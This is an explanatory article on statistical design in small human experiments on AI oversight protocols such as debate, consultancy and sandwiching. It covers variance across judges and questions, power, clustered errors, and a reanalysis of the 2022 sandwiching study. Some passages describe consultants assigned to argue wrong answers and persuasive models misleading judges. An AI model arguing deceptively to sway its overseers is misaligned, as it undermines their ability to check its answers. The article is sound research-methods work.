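# Statistical design pitfalls in small human experiments on AI oversight

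## What an oversight experiment with human judges measures

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems reliably on tasks where they may outperform the supervisor. Developers already use human feedback to train language models to give answers that people rate highly. But if the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one, training rewards answers that merely sound right. Researchers have proposed several procedures, called protocols, to help people make sound judgments in this situation. Most have AI systems argue or explain in front of the person who decides, called the judge. In some studies, a weaker model is the judge instead.

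A test of a protocol needs a set of questions, judges, and a count of how often the judges pick the right answer. Published experiments have used from five judges per task to about five hundred.

### Why the questions have known answers

Researchers worry about situations where nobody can check an AI's answer, but nobody could score the judges in those situations either. So researchers build a smaller version with questions that somebody can already answer, withhold the answers from the judges, and measure how well the judges do.

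In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of sandwiching, a design in which the model is more capable than the non-expert judges but less capable than experts. The judges may use the model as they like but may not consult the experts, who mark the answers at the end. In practice, the answer key of an existing question set usually replaces the experts, as it did in this study. Bowman and colleagues wanted a method that non-experts could get right at the first attempt, because in real use no one would mark the answers.

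Experiments differ in how they create the gap between judge and AI. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about a short story that only the debaters could read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead picked ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and relied on a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.5, knowing more than the people they recruited online. Hiding a text gives a cleaner gap but a rather special one, since an AI that has a document the judge lacks differs from an AI that reasons better than the judge.

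### One question in four settings

Carro and colleagues give the example of a supersonic aircraft accident in 2000. Either it was a commercial flight and the accident disrupted an existing market, or it was a test flight and the accident showed that such aircraft were not feasible. The aircraft was in fact a Concorde on a commercial flight.

In a simple sandwiching test, a judge who knows little about aviation answers a question about it and can chat with a model before choosing. The model probably learned a good deal about aviation in training but may still get the question wrong. The experimenters then check the judge's choice with an aviation historian or against an answer key.

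In a debate, one debater must argue for the commercial flight and the other for the test flight. Carro and colleagues used two copies of the same model, gave each three turns of at most 100 words, and had both write at once, so that each saw only the earlier rounds. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. The method relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Here, the debater assigned the test flight has to explain away the paying passengers while the opponent keeps bringing them up.

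Consultancy removes the opponent, leaving a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer and takes questions from the judge. The assigned answer is correct half the time. When it is wrong, the adviser insists on the test flight and nobody contradicts it. Michael and colleagues designed this to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model has learned only to sound truthful.

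In open consultancy the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. A capable model would presumably argue for the commercial flight, and a judge who simply agreed would be correct. When the model is mistaken, agreeing with it leads the judge to the wrong answer. This is close to the ordinary situation that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. How often a judge would be correct by always agreeing depends on the model and the questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that their consultant preferred the correct answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

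### Accuracy, probability and calibration

A session is one judge answering one question under one protocol. Accuracy is the share of sessions in which the judge picks the correct answer. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how sure the judge was, so a judge who is 51% confident in an answer counts the same as one who is certain of it.

Several studies therefore ask for a probability. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, with a penalty of 0.05 for each extra round the judge requested. Before that penalty, a judge who always says 50% scores −1. Putting 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15, and putting 90% on the wrong one scores about −3.3. Confident mistakes can give a low average to judges who are usually right. Judges who dealt with human consultants were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24,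 worse than if they had said 50% at the start. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of that shortfall.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To measure it, researchers sort judgments into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time, so they were overconfident at that level. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a judge can supervise, because a judge who reports 50% confidence on every question and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero but does no better than guessing.

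These outcomes can conflict within one trial. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let people question a language model about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and showed half of them arguments for both answers beforehand. That half reached 73% accuracy, against 69% for the others, although the difference in improvement between the groups was not significant in the regression. The same half did worse on the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). Anyone who chose the outcome after looking at the data could report either that the arguments helped or that they hurt. Recchia and colleagues had registered their analyses in advance, which removes most of that freedom.

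### Helped, compared with what?

Khan and colleagues report that human judges reached 60% accuracy unaided, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. The benefit of debate is therefore 28 percentage points if the baseline is unaided judges and 10 if it is consultancy.

The larger figure shows that the debaters helped the judges, which is easy when they can quote from a story the judge has never seen. The smaller figure is closer to the benefit of adding an opposing debater, but it also depends on how badly judges do with consultancy, where the consultant is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues, who used language models as judges, call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. In their experiments, debate beat consultancy on every task, but on tasks without a hidden text it had little or no advantage over a judge answering the question alone.

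Comparing the judges with the model alone is a harder test. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, a gain of 16 points. But the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so the judges would have done better by always accepting them. Their supervision lowered accuracy below the model's own because they rejected correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

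Consultancy with assigned answers cannot reveal this problem, because a judge who always defers to the model scores 50% by construction. Open consultancy can reveal it, and its sessions can also be split by whether the model was right. The split helps distinguish a judge who catches the model's errors from one who never objects. The two may have the same overall accuracy, but only the first is useful as an overseer.

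A judge who always defers to the model usually gets the same score as the model alone. The scores differ when researchers get better answers from the model than the judge would have seen, for instance by having it reason at length first. A fair test of human judgment then requires judges to beat both scores.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose four judges each answer the same five questions under one protocol. The data below are invented, and 1 marks a correct answer.

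| Judge | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Correct | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 14 of 20 |

Accuracy over the twenty sessions is 70%, but another twenty would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation, about 10 percentage points for twenty unrelated answers at this accuracy. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side, here from 50% to 90%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

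A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. It is not the probability that the protocol is useless, and it applies only to the comparison being tested. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before the debate and again after it. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and the p-value for that change was 0.028. Among judges in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

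The percentages are consistent with 92 debate judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after, and 80 consultancy judges, of whom 39 were right at the end. The debate judges' final accuracy has a 95% interval of about 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. They were 9 points more accurate than the consultancy judges, with an interval from about −6 to +24. So there is fairly good evidence that debate moved judges from their first answers toward the correct ones, but weak evidence that it made them more accurate than consultancy would have. The debate group also started below 50%, so flipping coins would be expected to raise its accuracy by about nine points.

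Power is the probability that an experiment gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Recchia and colleagues calculated that 192 participants would give them 85% power to detect a small effect in their comparison with the model alone. When power is low, a finding of no difference is only weak evidence that there is none. Low power can also distort significant findings. If only overestimates of the effect are large enough to reach significance, the published effects will tend to be too big.

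The simple form of this arithmetic assumes independent observations, meaning that once the overall accuracy is known, one answer doesn't help predict the next. The invented table breaks that assumption for both judges and questions. Judge A answers every question correctly, and all the other judges get Q4 wrong. Accuracy drops to 60% without A and rises to 81% without Q4. Twenty sessions from four people and five questions therefore provide less information about people and questions in general than twenty sessions with a new person and a new question each time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) accordingly lists the number of decision-makers in a trial separately from the number of decisions.

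A table like this one comes from a crossed design, in which the same judges answer many of the same questions. Statisticians often analyse such data with random effects. They treat the four judges as a sample from a larger population of possible judges, estimate how much that population varies, and widen the interval to account for the variation. They can do the same for questions. Judges may also differ in how much a protocol helps them, and the analysis has to allow for that separately. With only four judges, any estimate of how much judges vary is rough.

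Carro and colleagues avoided part of the problem by giving each participant a single debate, so no participant is counted twice, although the questions still cluster in ten subjects. Michael and colleagues had 413 sessions from 19 participants. They note that their tests treat the sessions as independent, which is not strictly true, and they add checks for this.

### Three claims that need different evidence

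"Debate helps judges" can mean that the particular judges in an experiment did better on the particular questions they were given than they would have without debate. Random assignment and a suitable comparison are enough to support this claim, even with few judges, if each judge completes enough sessions.

A headline percentage can also be a claim about judges and questions that haven't been tested, and most readers take it that way. This claim is much harder to support. The judges have to resemble the people who would do the job, the questions have to resemble the ones those people would face, and there must be enough of both to estimate how much they vary. Extra sessions with judge A would make the estimate for judge A more precise, but they wouldn't show how much judges differ from one another.

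The claim that matters most for scalable oversight is that the benefit persists as models improve. An experiment with only one model cannot establish this, however many judges it has, because it gives a single point on a trend. Khan and colleagues varied the strength of the models, using language models as judges, and found that more persuasive debaters raised judge accuracy while more persuasive consultants lowered it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues (2025) found lower success rates under every protocol they tested as the overseen system grew stronger. A real effect can also be temporary. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data of Bowman and colleagues and concluded that the judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

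## How the numbers of judges and questions limit precision

Suppose researchers want to know whether debate makes judges more accurate than consultancy does. They recruit J judges and prepare Q questions, and every judge answers every question once, which makes J × Q sessions. Each judge answers half of the questions with debate and half with consultancy. For each question, half of the judges get debate and the other half get consultancy. Statisticians call this design counterbalanced. One advantage is that no judge sees the same question twice.

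The estimated effect is the accuracy with debate minus the accuracy with consultancy. Its variance, the square of its standard error, is approximately

V_judges / J + V_questions / Q + 4 × V_residual / (J × Q)

Here V_judges is the variance of the effect across judges, V_questions is its variance across questions, and V_residual is the variance remaining in single answers. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give an equivalent formula for many designs used in psychology. Theirs looks different because they code the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes their variances of the effect a quarter of those here.

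### Where the formula comes from

A judge's accuracy on a question depends partly on the judge's general skill and partly on how easy the question is. Neither affects the comparison in this design, because each judge and each question has as many debate sessions as consultancy sessions. A skilled judge or an easy question therefore raises both averages equally.

Differences in how much debate helps don't cancel. Each judge benefits from debate by a different amount, and the estimate includes the average benefit across the J judges. If the judges are drawn independently, this average has variance V_judges / J, where V_judges is the variance of the benefit across judges. Adding questions measures each judge's benefit more precisely but doesn't shrink this term, because it adds no judges. Similarly, the question term shrinks with more questions but not with more judges.

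The residual term covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention, a lucky guess, or a judge happening to know the subject of one question. Each protocol's average comes from half of the sessions, so its variance is V_residual divided by JQ/2. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, which gives the factor of 4. Right-or-wrong answers are very noisy. At 70% accuracy, a single answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. Differences among judges and questions account for a little of that variance, so 0.21 slightly overstates the residual. The formula also assumes that effects add up, which works reasonably well in the middle of the accuracy scale but badly near 100%, where judges have no room to improve.

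If each judge worked with only one protocol, differences in skill would no longer cancel out, and the variance would gain a term equal to four times the variance of skill divided by the number of judges, J. For 20 judges whose general accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, that term alone gives a standard error of 4.5 points. This is why Judd and colleagues advise having every participant work in both conditions where feasible.

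### Four judges or twenty

If the benefit of debate averaged 10 points and varied between judges with a standard deviation of 8 points, roughly one judge in ten would do worse with debate than with consultancy. The standard deviation here is an assumption for illustration, but not an unreasonably large one.

With unlimited questions, only the judge term remains, so four judges give a standard error of 8/√4 = 4 points. Because the researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from only four people, the 95% interval should use the t distribution. With three degrees of freedom, meaning three independent pieces of information about how much judges vary, the multiplier is 3.18 instead of the 1.96 that applies when the standard deviation is known. The interval is therefore about ±12.7 points, compared with ±8 under the usual rule of two standard errors. Twenty judges give a standard error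 of 1.8 points, a multiplier of 2.09 and an interval of about ±3.7 points.

The larger multiplier is warranted because a standard deviation estimated from only a few judges is imprecise. If the standard deviation across four judges is 8 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 4.5 to 30 points. With twenty judges, it runs from about 6 to 12.

Real experiments have a limited number of sessions, so the residual variance matters too. The table shows five ways to divide 1,600 sessions. It keeps the standard deviation between judges at 8 points, assumes a standard deviation between questions of 10 points, and uses a residual variance of 0.21. The last column shows the chance of a "significant" result if debate has no benefit on average and the analyst treats all sessions as independent.

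| Judges | Questions | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | False positives if sessions are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 4.6 | ±15 | 33% |
| 20 | 80 | 3.1 | ±6 | 15% |
| 40 | 40 | 3.1 | ±6 | 14% |
| 80 | 20 | 3.3 | ±7 | 18% |
| 400 | 4 | 5.5 | ±17 | 42% |

An analyst who treated the sessions as independent would report a standard error of 2.3 points in every row. The designs in the middle are the most precise, and their precision differs little between 20 judges and 80. Both extremes are imprecise, and an experiment with 400 judges and four questions is, despite its many judges, less precise than one with four judges and 400 questions.

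Judd and colleagues show that when the number of questions is fixed, adding participants raises power only up to a ceiling, which can be far below 100%. The same is true of adding questions when the number of participants is fixed. If debate really adds 10 points, four judges from the example have at most a 41% chance of producing a significant result, however many questions they answer. Twenty judges with enough questions would almost always produce one.

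It is therefore better to enlarge whichever sample is smaller, judges or questions, unless one source of variation is much greater than the other. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of lie-detection research in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge. Oversight experiments that train their judges and give them long transcripts tend to have too few judges instead.

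Researchers can also add questions without increasing the number each judge answers. In one example from Judd and colleagues, 30 participants give 15 responses each. The study uses 15 items if everyone gets the same set, 45 if three groups of ten get separate sets, and 450 if each participant gets a separate set. Adding questions is expensive in oversight work because each one needs a reliable answer and a new debate.

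### Questions are a sample too

Psychologists noticed the problem with questions long before anyone ran an oversight experiment. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticised colleagues for testing a handful of words and then drawing conclusions about language in general. They treated their participants, but not their words, as a sample from a larger population. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, where a "fixed" effect is one that applies only to the items in the experiment.

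Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. In extreme cases, the usual tests gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. But the tests Clark had proposed as a remedy were very conservative when items varied little.

Researchers continued to ignore variation among stimuli despite the earlier warning. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed substantial bias in analyses that ignored either participants or stimuli, and recommended mixed-effects models that include both. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (2017). In 63 of them, the researchers should have generalised over stimuli, but Westfall and colleagues knew of no primary study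 in the field that had appropriately modelled participants and stimuli together.

Their simulations also show that adding judges can make the standard model more misleading. With moderate variation between stimuli, 16 participants and 64 stimuli, the correct model reduced the standardised effect by 17% on average compared with the standard model. With 64 participants and 16 stimuli, it reduced the effect by 67%. Adding participants reduces the error that the standard model includes, but not the error from variation between stimuli, which it omits, so the analyst becomes more confident without good reason. An online experiment that puts a few questions to hundreds of people runs this risk.

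### The design effect and when it misleads

To quickly judge how much information repeated answers from the same person contain, survey statisticians multiply the variance expected from independent answers by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. Here m is the number of answers per person, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between people.

Suppose 20 judges each complete 20 sessions, and their general accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance between judges is 0.01 out of a total of 0.21, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.048. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.048 = 1.9, which means the 400 sessions give about as much precision as 210 independent ones. With four judges and 100 sessions each, the design effect is 5.7, and the 400 sessions are equivalent to about 70 independent ones.

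This correction is right for a single figure, such as "judges were 70% accurate with debate", and for a comparison in which each judge works with only one protocol. It overstates the uncertainty when the same judges work with both, because the correlation between a judge's answers comes mostly from general skill, which cancels in the comparison. If debate helped every judge equally, using the same judges repeatedly would make the comparison slightly more precise than the formula for independent answers implies.

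The variation in benefit between judges still inflates the variance. With the standard deviation of 8 points from the earlier example, and ignoring differences between questions, it multiplies the variance by about 1.1 for the 20 judges and 1.7 for the four. Applying a design effect of 5.7 to a within-judge comparison therefore overstates the loss of precision, but having judges "serve as their own controls" does not eliminate it. The correct factor depends on how much the benefit varies, which cannot be determined from an intraclass correlation computed from overall accuracy.

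### Standard errors when there are few judges

Clustered standard errors are the common remedy for repeated answers from the same judge. The software adds up the unexplained part of each judge's answers, squares the totals and combines them, so the method allows for any correlation among a judge's answers. However, it assumes that there are many judges.

Suppose each judge completes the same number of sessions with each protocol, and the analyst averages the judges' individual benefits. Clustering by judge without a correction then produces too many false positives, for two reasons. First, it measures each judge's distance from the sample average, which lies closer to the judges than the true average does. With four judges, this makes the variance a quarter too small. Second, the analyst uses the multiplier 1.96, which treats the standard error as exact even though it comes from only four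 numbers. If the judges' benefits follow a normal distribution, the two errors together raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 19%. With 20 judges, the rate is about 7%, which is tolerable.

Several corrections exist:

- In the balanced case above, the analyst can compute one difference per judge and run an ordinary t-test on the differences. This restores the 5% rate, and it is so simple that there is little excuse for omitting it.
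- When judges complete unequal numbers of sessions, bias-reduced clustered standard errors (often labelled CR2) enlarge the residuals to offset the shrinkage. Analysts combine them with the Satterthwaite approximation, which estimates the degrees of freedom from the data.
- The Kenward–Roger method makes similar adjustments to mixed-effects models, which need a random slope for judges if the benefit varies between them.
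- The wild cluster bootstrap flips the signs of all of a judge's residuals together, at random, and recomputes the result many times to see how large an effect chance could produce.

The number of judges limits how small the p-value from a sign-flipping test can be. With four judges, there are 16 possible patterns of signs. The observed pattern and its mirror image give equally large effects, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/16 = 0.125. With five judges, the minimum is 0.0625. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six judges, and with exactly six, every judge must benefit.

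Researchers can get much smaller p-values by reshuffling which questions each judge received with debate, since even four judges allow an enormous number of reshuffles. This is a legitimate test, but only of whether the protocol made any difference for these judges on these questions, so the result doesn't generalise to other people. The other corrections don't fully account for the questions either, because clustering by judge ignores variation between questions. Analysts can cluster by both judge and question, but then they need a decent number of each.

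### Why significant estimates from small experiments are too large

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, show how to calculate how much low power inflates significant estimates. They imagine repeating the same design many times with a given true effect, then look only at the significant results. The share of these that point in the wrong direction is the Type S (sign) error rate. The average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect is the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error.

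The risks of exaggerating an effect and of getting its sign wrong both depend on how large the true effect is compared with the standard error. When the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, power is 80%, the exaggeration ratio is 1.12 and wrong signs practically never occur. When the true effect is one standard error, power is only 17%. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it falls below about 10%.

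The next table applies this to oversight experiments, assuming a true 5-point advantage for debate over consultancy and the same variation as before. The figures are approximate and use the t distribution, so they apply when the data are analyzed correctly.

| Judges | Questions | Standard error (points) | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average size of significant estimates (points) |
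|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 8.4 | 7% | 11% | 16 |
| 20 | 40 | 4.0 | 22% | under 1% | 10 |
| 40 | 100 | 2.2 | 62% | almost none | 6 |

With four judges, a significant result exaggerates the effect about threefold, and one in nine significant results would lead researchers to prefer the worse protocol. Many of these results come from panels whose judges happened to resemble each other, which made the estimated standard error too small. The middle row is perhaps more worrying, because an experiment with 20 judges and 800 sessions looks respectable, but its significant estimates would average twice the true effect. Comparing the benefit of debate between a weaker and a stronger model requires an even larger sample.

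Gelman and Carlin's published example has similar proportions. A study of voting preferences reported a difference of 17 percentage points between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. Election polls rarely move that much, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the upper end of what was plausible. With a true difference of 2 points and a standard error of 8.1 points, the study had 6% power. A significant result would have a 24% chance of having the wrong sign and would exaggerate the size of the difference almost tenfold on average.

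A power calculation depends on the assumed true effect. Gelman and Carlin argue that this value should come from outside the study, because a small study that reaches significance will look adequately powered if researchers use its own inflated estimate. This advice is hard to follow in oversight research because there are few earlier experiments, they use different questions and models, and their estimates may be inflated for the same reason. A sensible approach is to repeat the calculation for a range of effects, including small ones, and check whether the conclusion changes.

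### How radiologists deal with the same problem

Researchers who compare medical imaging methods have long worked with few judges and few questions, because radiologists' time is expensive and cases with a confirmed diagnosis are limited. A new method may also help some radiologists more than others, and may show some tumours more clearly than others. The standard solution is the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several radiologists interpret the same cases with each method. A biopsy or later follow-up usually supplies the correct answer. Researchers also use this design to compare radiologists with and without computer aids, which is very close to an oversight experiment.

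In the fully crossed version, each radiologist reads every case with both methods, usually some weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. The second reading doubles the number of sessions, which halves the residual term. Any lasting match between a reader and a case, such as a radiologist's experience with one rare tumour, affects both readings, so it cancels out of the comparison between methods. The judge and question terms don't change. Oversight researchers can't simply copy this design, because a judge who has read a whole debate about a question may remember it better than a radiologist remembers one scan among hundreds.

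These studies usually measure the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a diseased case higher than a healthy one. Each area summarises all of a reader's cases, so a single session has no score to put into an ordinary model. The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method gets around this by recalculating the area with one case left out at a time. The change shows how much that case contributed, and the analyst can then treat both readers and cases as random. The Obuchowski–Rockette method uses the readers' areas directly and estimates the correlation between their errors that comes from reading the same cases.

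Analysts of multi-reader studies distinguish results that generalise to new readers and new cases from results that generalise only to new cases. If a panel is too small to support the broader claim, they can still make the narrower one and say that it is narrower. Oversight researchers could do the same without collecting more data.

### When a small panel is enough

A single judge can settle some questions, such as whether at least one non-expert can supervise a model on a hard task. Suppose a judge answers 100 comparable questions, half randomly assigned to be answered with debate and half without help, and accuracy is 80% with debate and 50% without. The 95% interval for that judge's gain is about 12 to 48 points. This is good evidence that debate helped this judge on questions of this kind, and results from other judges could not overturn it. Similarly, one judge whom a protocol reliably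 misleads is enough to refute the claim that the protocol is safe for everyone.

Even five judges allow some generalisation to the population. If five randomly chosen judges all truly benefit, then with 95% confidence at least 55% of the population does. This bound is weak, but it requires no assumption about how benefits are distributed. Each judge does need enough sessions to show a real benefit, and the five can't have been picked for being good at the task.

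A small panel of judges can also detect very large effects. In the earlier example, four judges with unlimited questions gave an interval of ±12.7 points. With an interval that wide, the 28-point gain over unaided judges that Khan and colleagues reported would still be distinguishable from zero, but their 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy would not. Such a panel could therefore show that access to a hidden text helps without showing which protocol makes better use of it.

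*Power, Dominance, and Constraint* describes a tradition in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, of having a few participants each complete a great many trials. This can work well when people's perceptual systems are alike, because V_judges is then small and most of the error comes from individual trials. The article still concludes that adding people gives the greatest power. Judging a debate also depends on reading skill, background knowledge and willingness to doubt a confident speaker, which all vary a good deal between people. Researchers who want to rely on a small panel should therefore publish each judge's results under each protocol, so that readers can see how much the benefit varied.

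## Five judges per task in the 2022 sandwiching experiment

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. A year later, Bowman and colleagues tried it with ten people, five for each of two tasks, and called the result a proof of concept. Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want software but can't fully specify or check the requirements document a model writes for them.

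### The tasks and the scores

The first task used MMLU, multiple-choice questions taken largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The second used QuALITY, reading-comprehension questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read a whole story. The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited and trained the judges, who earned nothing extra for correct answers. Each judge answered 100 questions with an AI assistant and a different 100 without it. Every question had four options, so random guessing would average 25% correct.

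The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. Judges could ask it anything and could reset the conversation, which cleared the assistant's memory of its earlier answers. On MMLU, they reset the conversation about twice per question.

Bowman and colleagues also measured the model without a judge. In the simplest version, they gave it the question and took the answer letter it gave the highest probability. In the strongest version, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained on human preferences selected the best attempt, and the first model used that attempt to answer. For MMLU, this version's prompt also included five other questions with their answers.

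| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judges, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unaided judges, majority vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, simplest version | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, strongest version | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Judges with the assistant, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Judges with the assistant, majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

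The average judge gained 18 points from the assistant on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, and beat the strongest version of the model by about 10 points on both. The largest gain Bowman and colleagues report, 36 points, is the difference between the judges' confidence-weighted majority votes on QuALITY with and without the assistant.

The MMLU task barely qualified as sandwiching because the model had little lead over the unaided judges. Individual judges were as accurate as the simplest version of the model, and their majority vote was as accurate as the strongest version. It isn't surprising that two equally accurate parties do better together if they know different things. The model had a clearer lead on QuALITY.

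The assistant also made the MMLU judges overconfident. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did, and their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points. The majority vote reached the maximum possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### The two removed judges

All these human scores come from four judges per task. Each task began with five, but one judge in each group did far better than the others without help, scoring 84% on MMLU against the others' average of 57%, and 89% on QuALITY against 49%. Both also beat the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues removed them because sandwiching requires judges who lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but from other dealings with the two, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

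That is a sensible reason, but the score used to exclude a judge was also the baseline for measuring the assistant's benefit, so removing the highest scorer was bound to lower that baseline. With all five judges, the unaided averages are (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 = 62.6% on MMLU and (4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5 = 56.7% on QuALITY, 5 and 8 points higher than the published figures.

Bowman and colleagues don't report how the two removed judges did with the assistant, so readers can't recalculate the gains exactly. If neither benefited, the average gain over five judges would be about 15 points on MMLU instead of 18, and 23 on QuALITY instead of 28. The gains would be smaller still if these two gave up correct answers because of the assistant, which is a risk when an able person consults a weaker adviser.

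The removal affects the comparison with the model alone much less. The removed judge would have had to score about 26% with the assistant, barely better than guessing, to pull the five-judge average on MMLU down to the model's 65.6%. The corresponding score for QuALITY is 27%. Keeping both judges would more likely have raised the assisted averages.

Removing a judge hides how much people differ. Even if the other four MMLU judges had been equally skilled, the five unaided scores would have a standard deviation of 12 points, and on QuALITY it would be 18. The removal may also hide differences in how much judges benefit from assistance. Suppose the four remaining MMLU judges each gained exactly 18.2 points and the removed one gained nothing. The standard deviation of the gains would then be 8 points, as in the earlier examples of panels with four and twenty judges, and the 95% interval for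 the average gain would run from about 4 to 25 points.

Bowman and colleagues admit to "a real but unavoidable selection effect" and add that it makes the assistant's failures harder to see. "Unavoidable" seems too strong. They could have screened candidates on separate questions, with a cut-off fixed in advance, or reported results with and without the two judges. Two out of ten is also not negligible. If an organisation hired overseers in the same way, anywhere from 3% to 56% of them might be able to beat the model unaided.

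### Did the judges really beat the model?

Every remaining judge scored above 71% with the assistant, and therefore above the strongest version of the model. But four successes out of four give a sign-test p-value of 0.125, the lowest possible with four judges. Different people worked on the two tasks, so one could pool the results, and eight successes out of eight give a p-value of 0.008.

The pooled figure is too optimistic, though, because the judges within a task all answered the same 100 questions. If those questions happened to be easy, all four scores would rise together. The model's own scores come from the full question sets that Bowman and colleagues sampled from, and the model might also have done better than usual on these 100.

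A t-test on the four scores would use more information than a sign test, but it requires the individual scores, which Bowman and colleagues don't give. On MMLU, the four judges averaged 75.4% and none scored below 71%. If their scores were similar, the p-value would be far below 0.05, but if three scored just above 71% and the fourth scored about 89%, it would be 0.11. On QuALITY, the p-value could be as high as 0.19.

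The uncertainty from the choice of questions depends on whether the judges made mistakes on the same ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, the 400 answers on MMLU would give a standard error of √(0.754 × 0.246 / 400), or 2.2 percentage points. If all four judges missed exactly the same questions, three of them would add no information, and the standard error would be √(0.754 × 0.246 / 100), or 4.3 points.

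The majority vote on MMLU suggests that the larger standard error is probably closer to the truth. If four judges were each right 75.4% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, a simple vote would be right on about 92% of questions. The actual vote was right on 78%, so the judges must have shared many of their mistakes. On QuALITY the vote did much better than the average judge, which suggests that the judges shared fewer mistakes there.

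The judges' 9.8-point advantage over the model on MMLU has a 95% interval of about 1 to 18 points with the larger standard error and about 6 to 14 with the smaller one, so these four people probably did beat the model on questions of this kind. Neither interval accounts for differences between these judges and others who might have done the work. Bowman and colleagues could have removed much of the uncertainty from the choice of questions by also reporting the model's accuracy on the same 100 questions, which would have taken almost no extra work.

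The evidence for a benefit over unaided judgment is stronger. Even if the judges always failed on the same questions, the interval for the benefit among the judges who remained would be about 5 to 31 points on MMLU and 15 to 41 on QuALITY.

### Longer conversations, more wrong answers

Bowman and colleagues thought the judges' questioning strategies had helped. On MMLU, judges asked the assistant for individual facts before asking about the whole question, or asked whether each option was true or false, resetting the conversation between options. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story to check them.

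These strategies didn't always work. In one published example, the judge had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The judge asked about laissez-faire and authoritarian leadership in separate conversations, and the assistant rejected both. The judge chose democratic leadership, but the right answer was authoritarian.

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, more questioning went with fewer correct answers. In 399 sessions with the assistant, judges sent an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages.

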